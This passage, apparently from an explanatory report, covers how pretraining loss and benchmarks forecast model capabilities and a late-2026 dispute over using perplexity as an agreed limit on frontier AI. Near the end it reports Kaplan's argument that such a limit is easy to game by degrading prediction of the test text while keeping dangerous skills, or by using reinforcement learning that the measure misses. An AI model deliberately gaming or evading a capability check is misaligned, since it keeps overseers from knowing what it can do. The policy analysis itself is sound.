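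The four stable benchmarks were GPQA, MMLU-Pro, BBH and MUSR, which tests reasoning about stories. The limit for the hardest MATH problems kept rising. The table gives the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the data, which runs to March 2026.

| Benchmark | Earliest limit | Latest limit |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 3% | 94% |
| MMLU-Pro | 15% | 52% |

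Developers also trained later models of this size on more text, so better methods don't explain the whole increase. When models with equal pretraining compute are compared, the mathematics limit rose mainly at the highest compute levels. Even so, a forecaster who used the early relationship between size and score would have missed nearly all of the rise in mathematics.

Zhang and colleagues also compared models straight after pretraining with the best versions that developers later made from them. The pretrained models scored close to those versions on MMLU-Pro, which depends heavily on knowledge, but far below them on the hardest MATH problems. Forecasts fitted only to pretrained models should therefore hold up better for knowledge than for mathematical reasoning.

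### Perplexity as a limit on capability

In November 2026 the question of what pretraining measures can reveal became a policy dispute. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their models may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). A company could pass each limit only after showing that it had adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested perplexity as the measure.

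Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so it carries the same information as loss. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a perplexity of 9, meaning the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among nine equally likely tokens. Perplexity is continuous and usually improves smoothly with pretraining, and a strong model can't reach its ceiling as quickly as a benchmark's. Du's experiments also give it some support, since four abilities appeared at about the same loss in models of different sizes. But loss values from different model families aren't directly comparable, so a limit that applied to several companies would need a common test text and a measure such as loss per byte.

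Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A company could make its model worse at predicting the test text without removing any dangerous skill. Training compute may not be a good substitute. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent gains in capability.

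Kaplan also objected that a perplexity limit would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, and the experiments above make this a serious concern. Yue and colleagues more than doubled a model's MATH500 score with less than a thousandth of the compute needed to pretrain a model of that size. Sun's model went from solving none of its puzzles to solving all of them with no further pretraining. A limit based on predicting ordinary text could have completely failed to detect that change.
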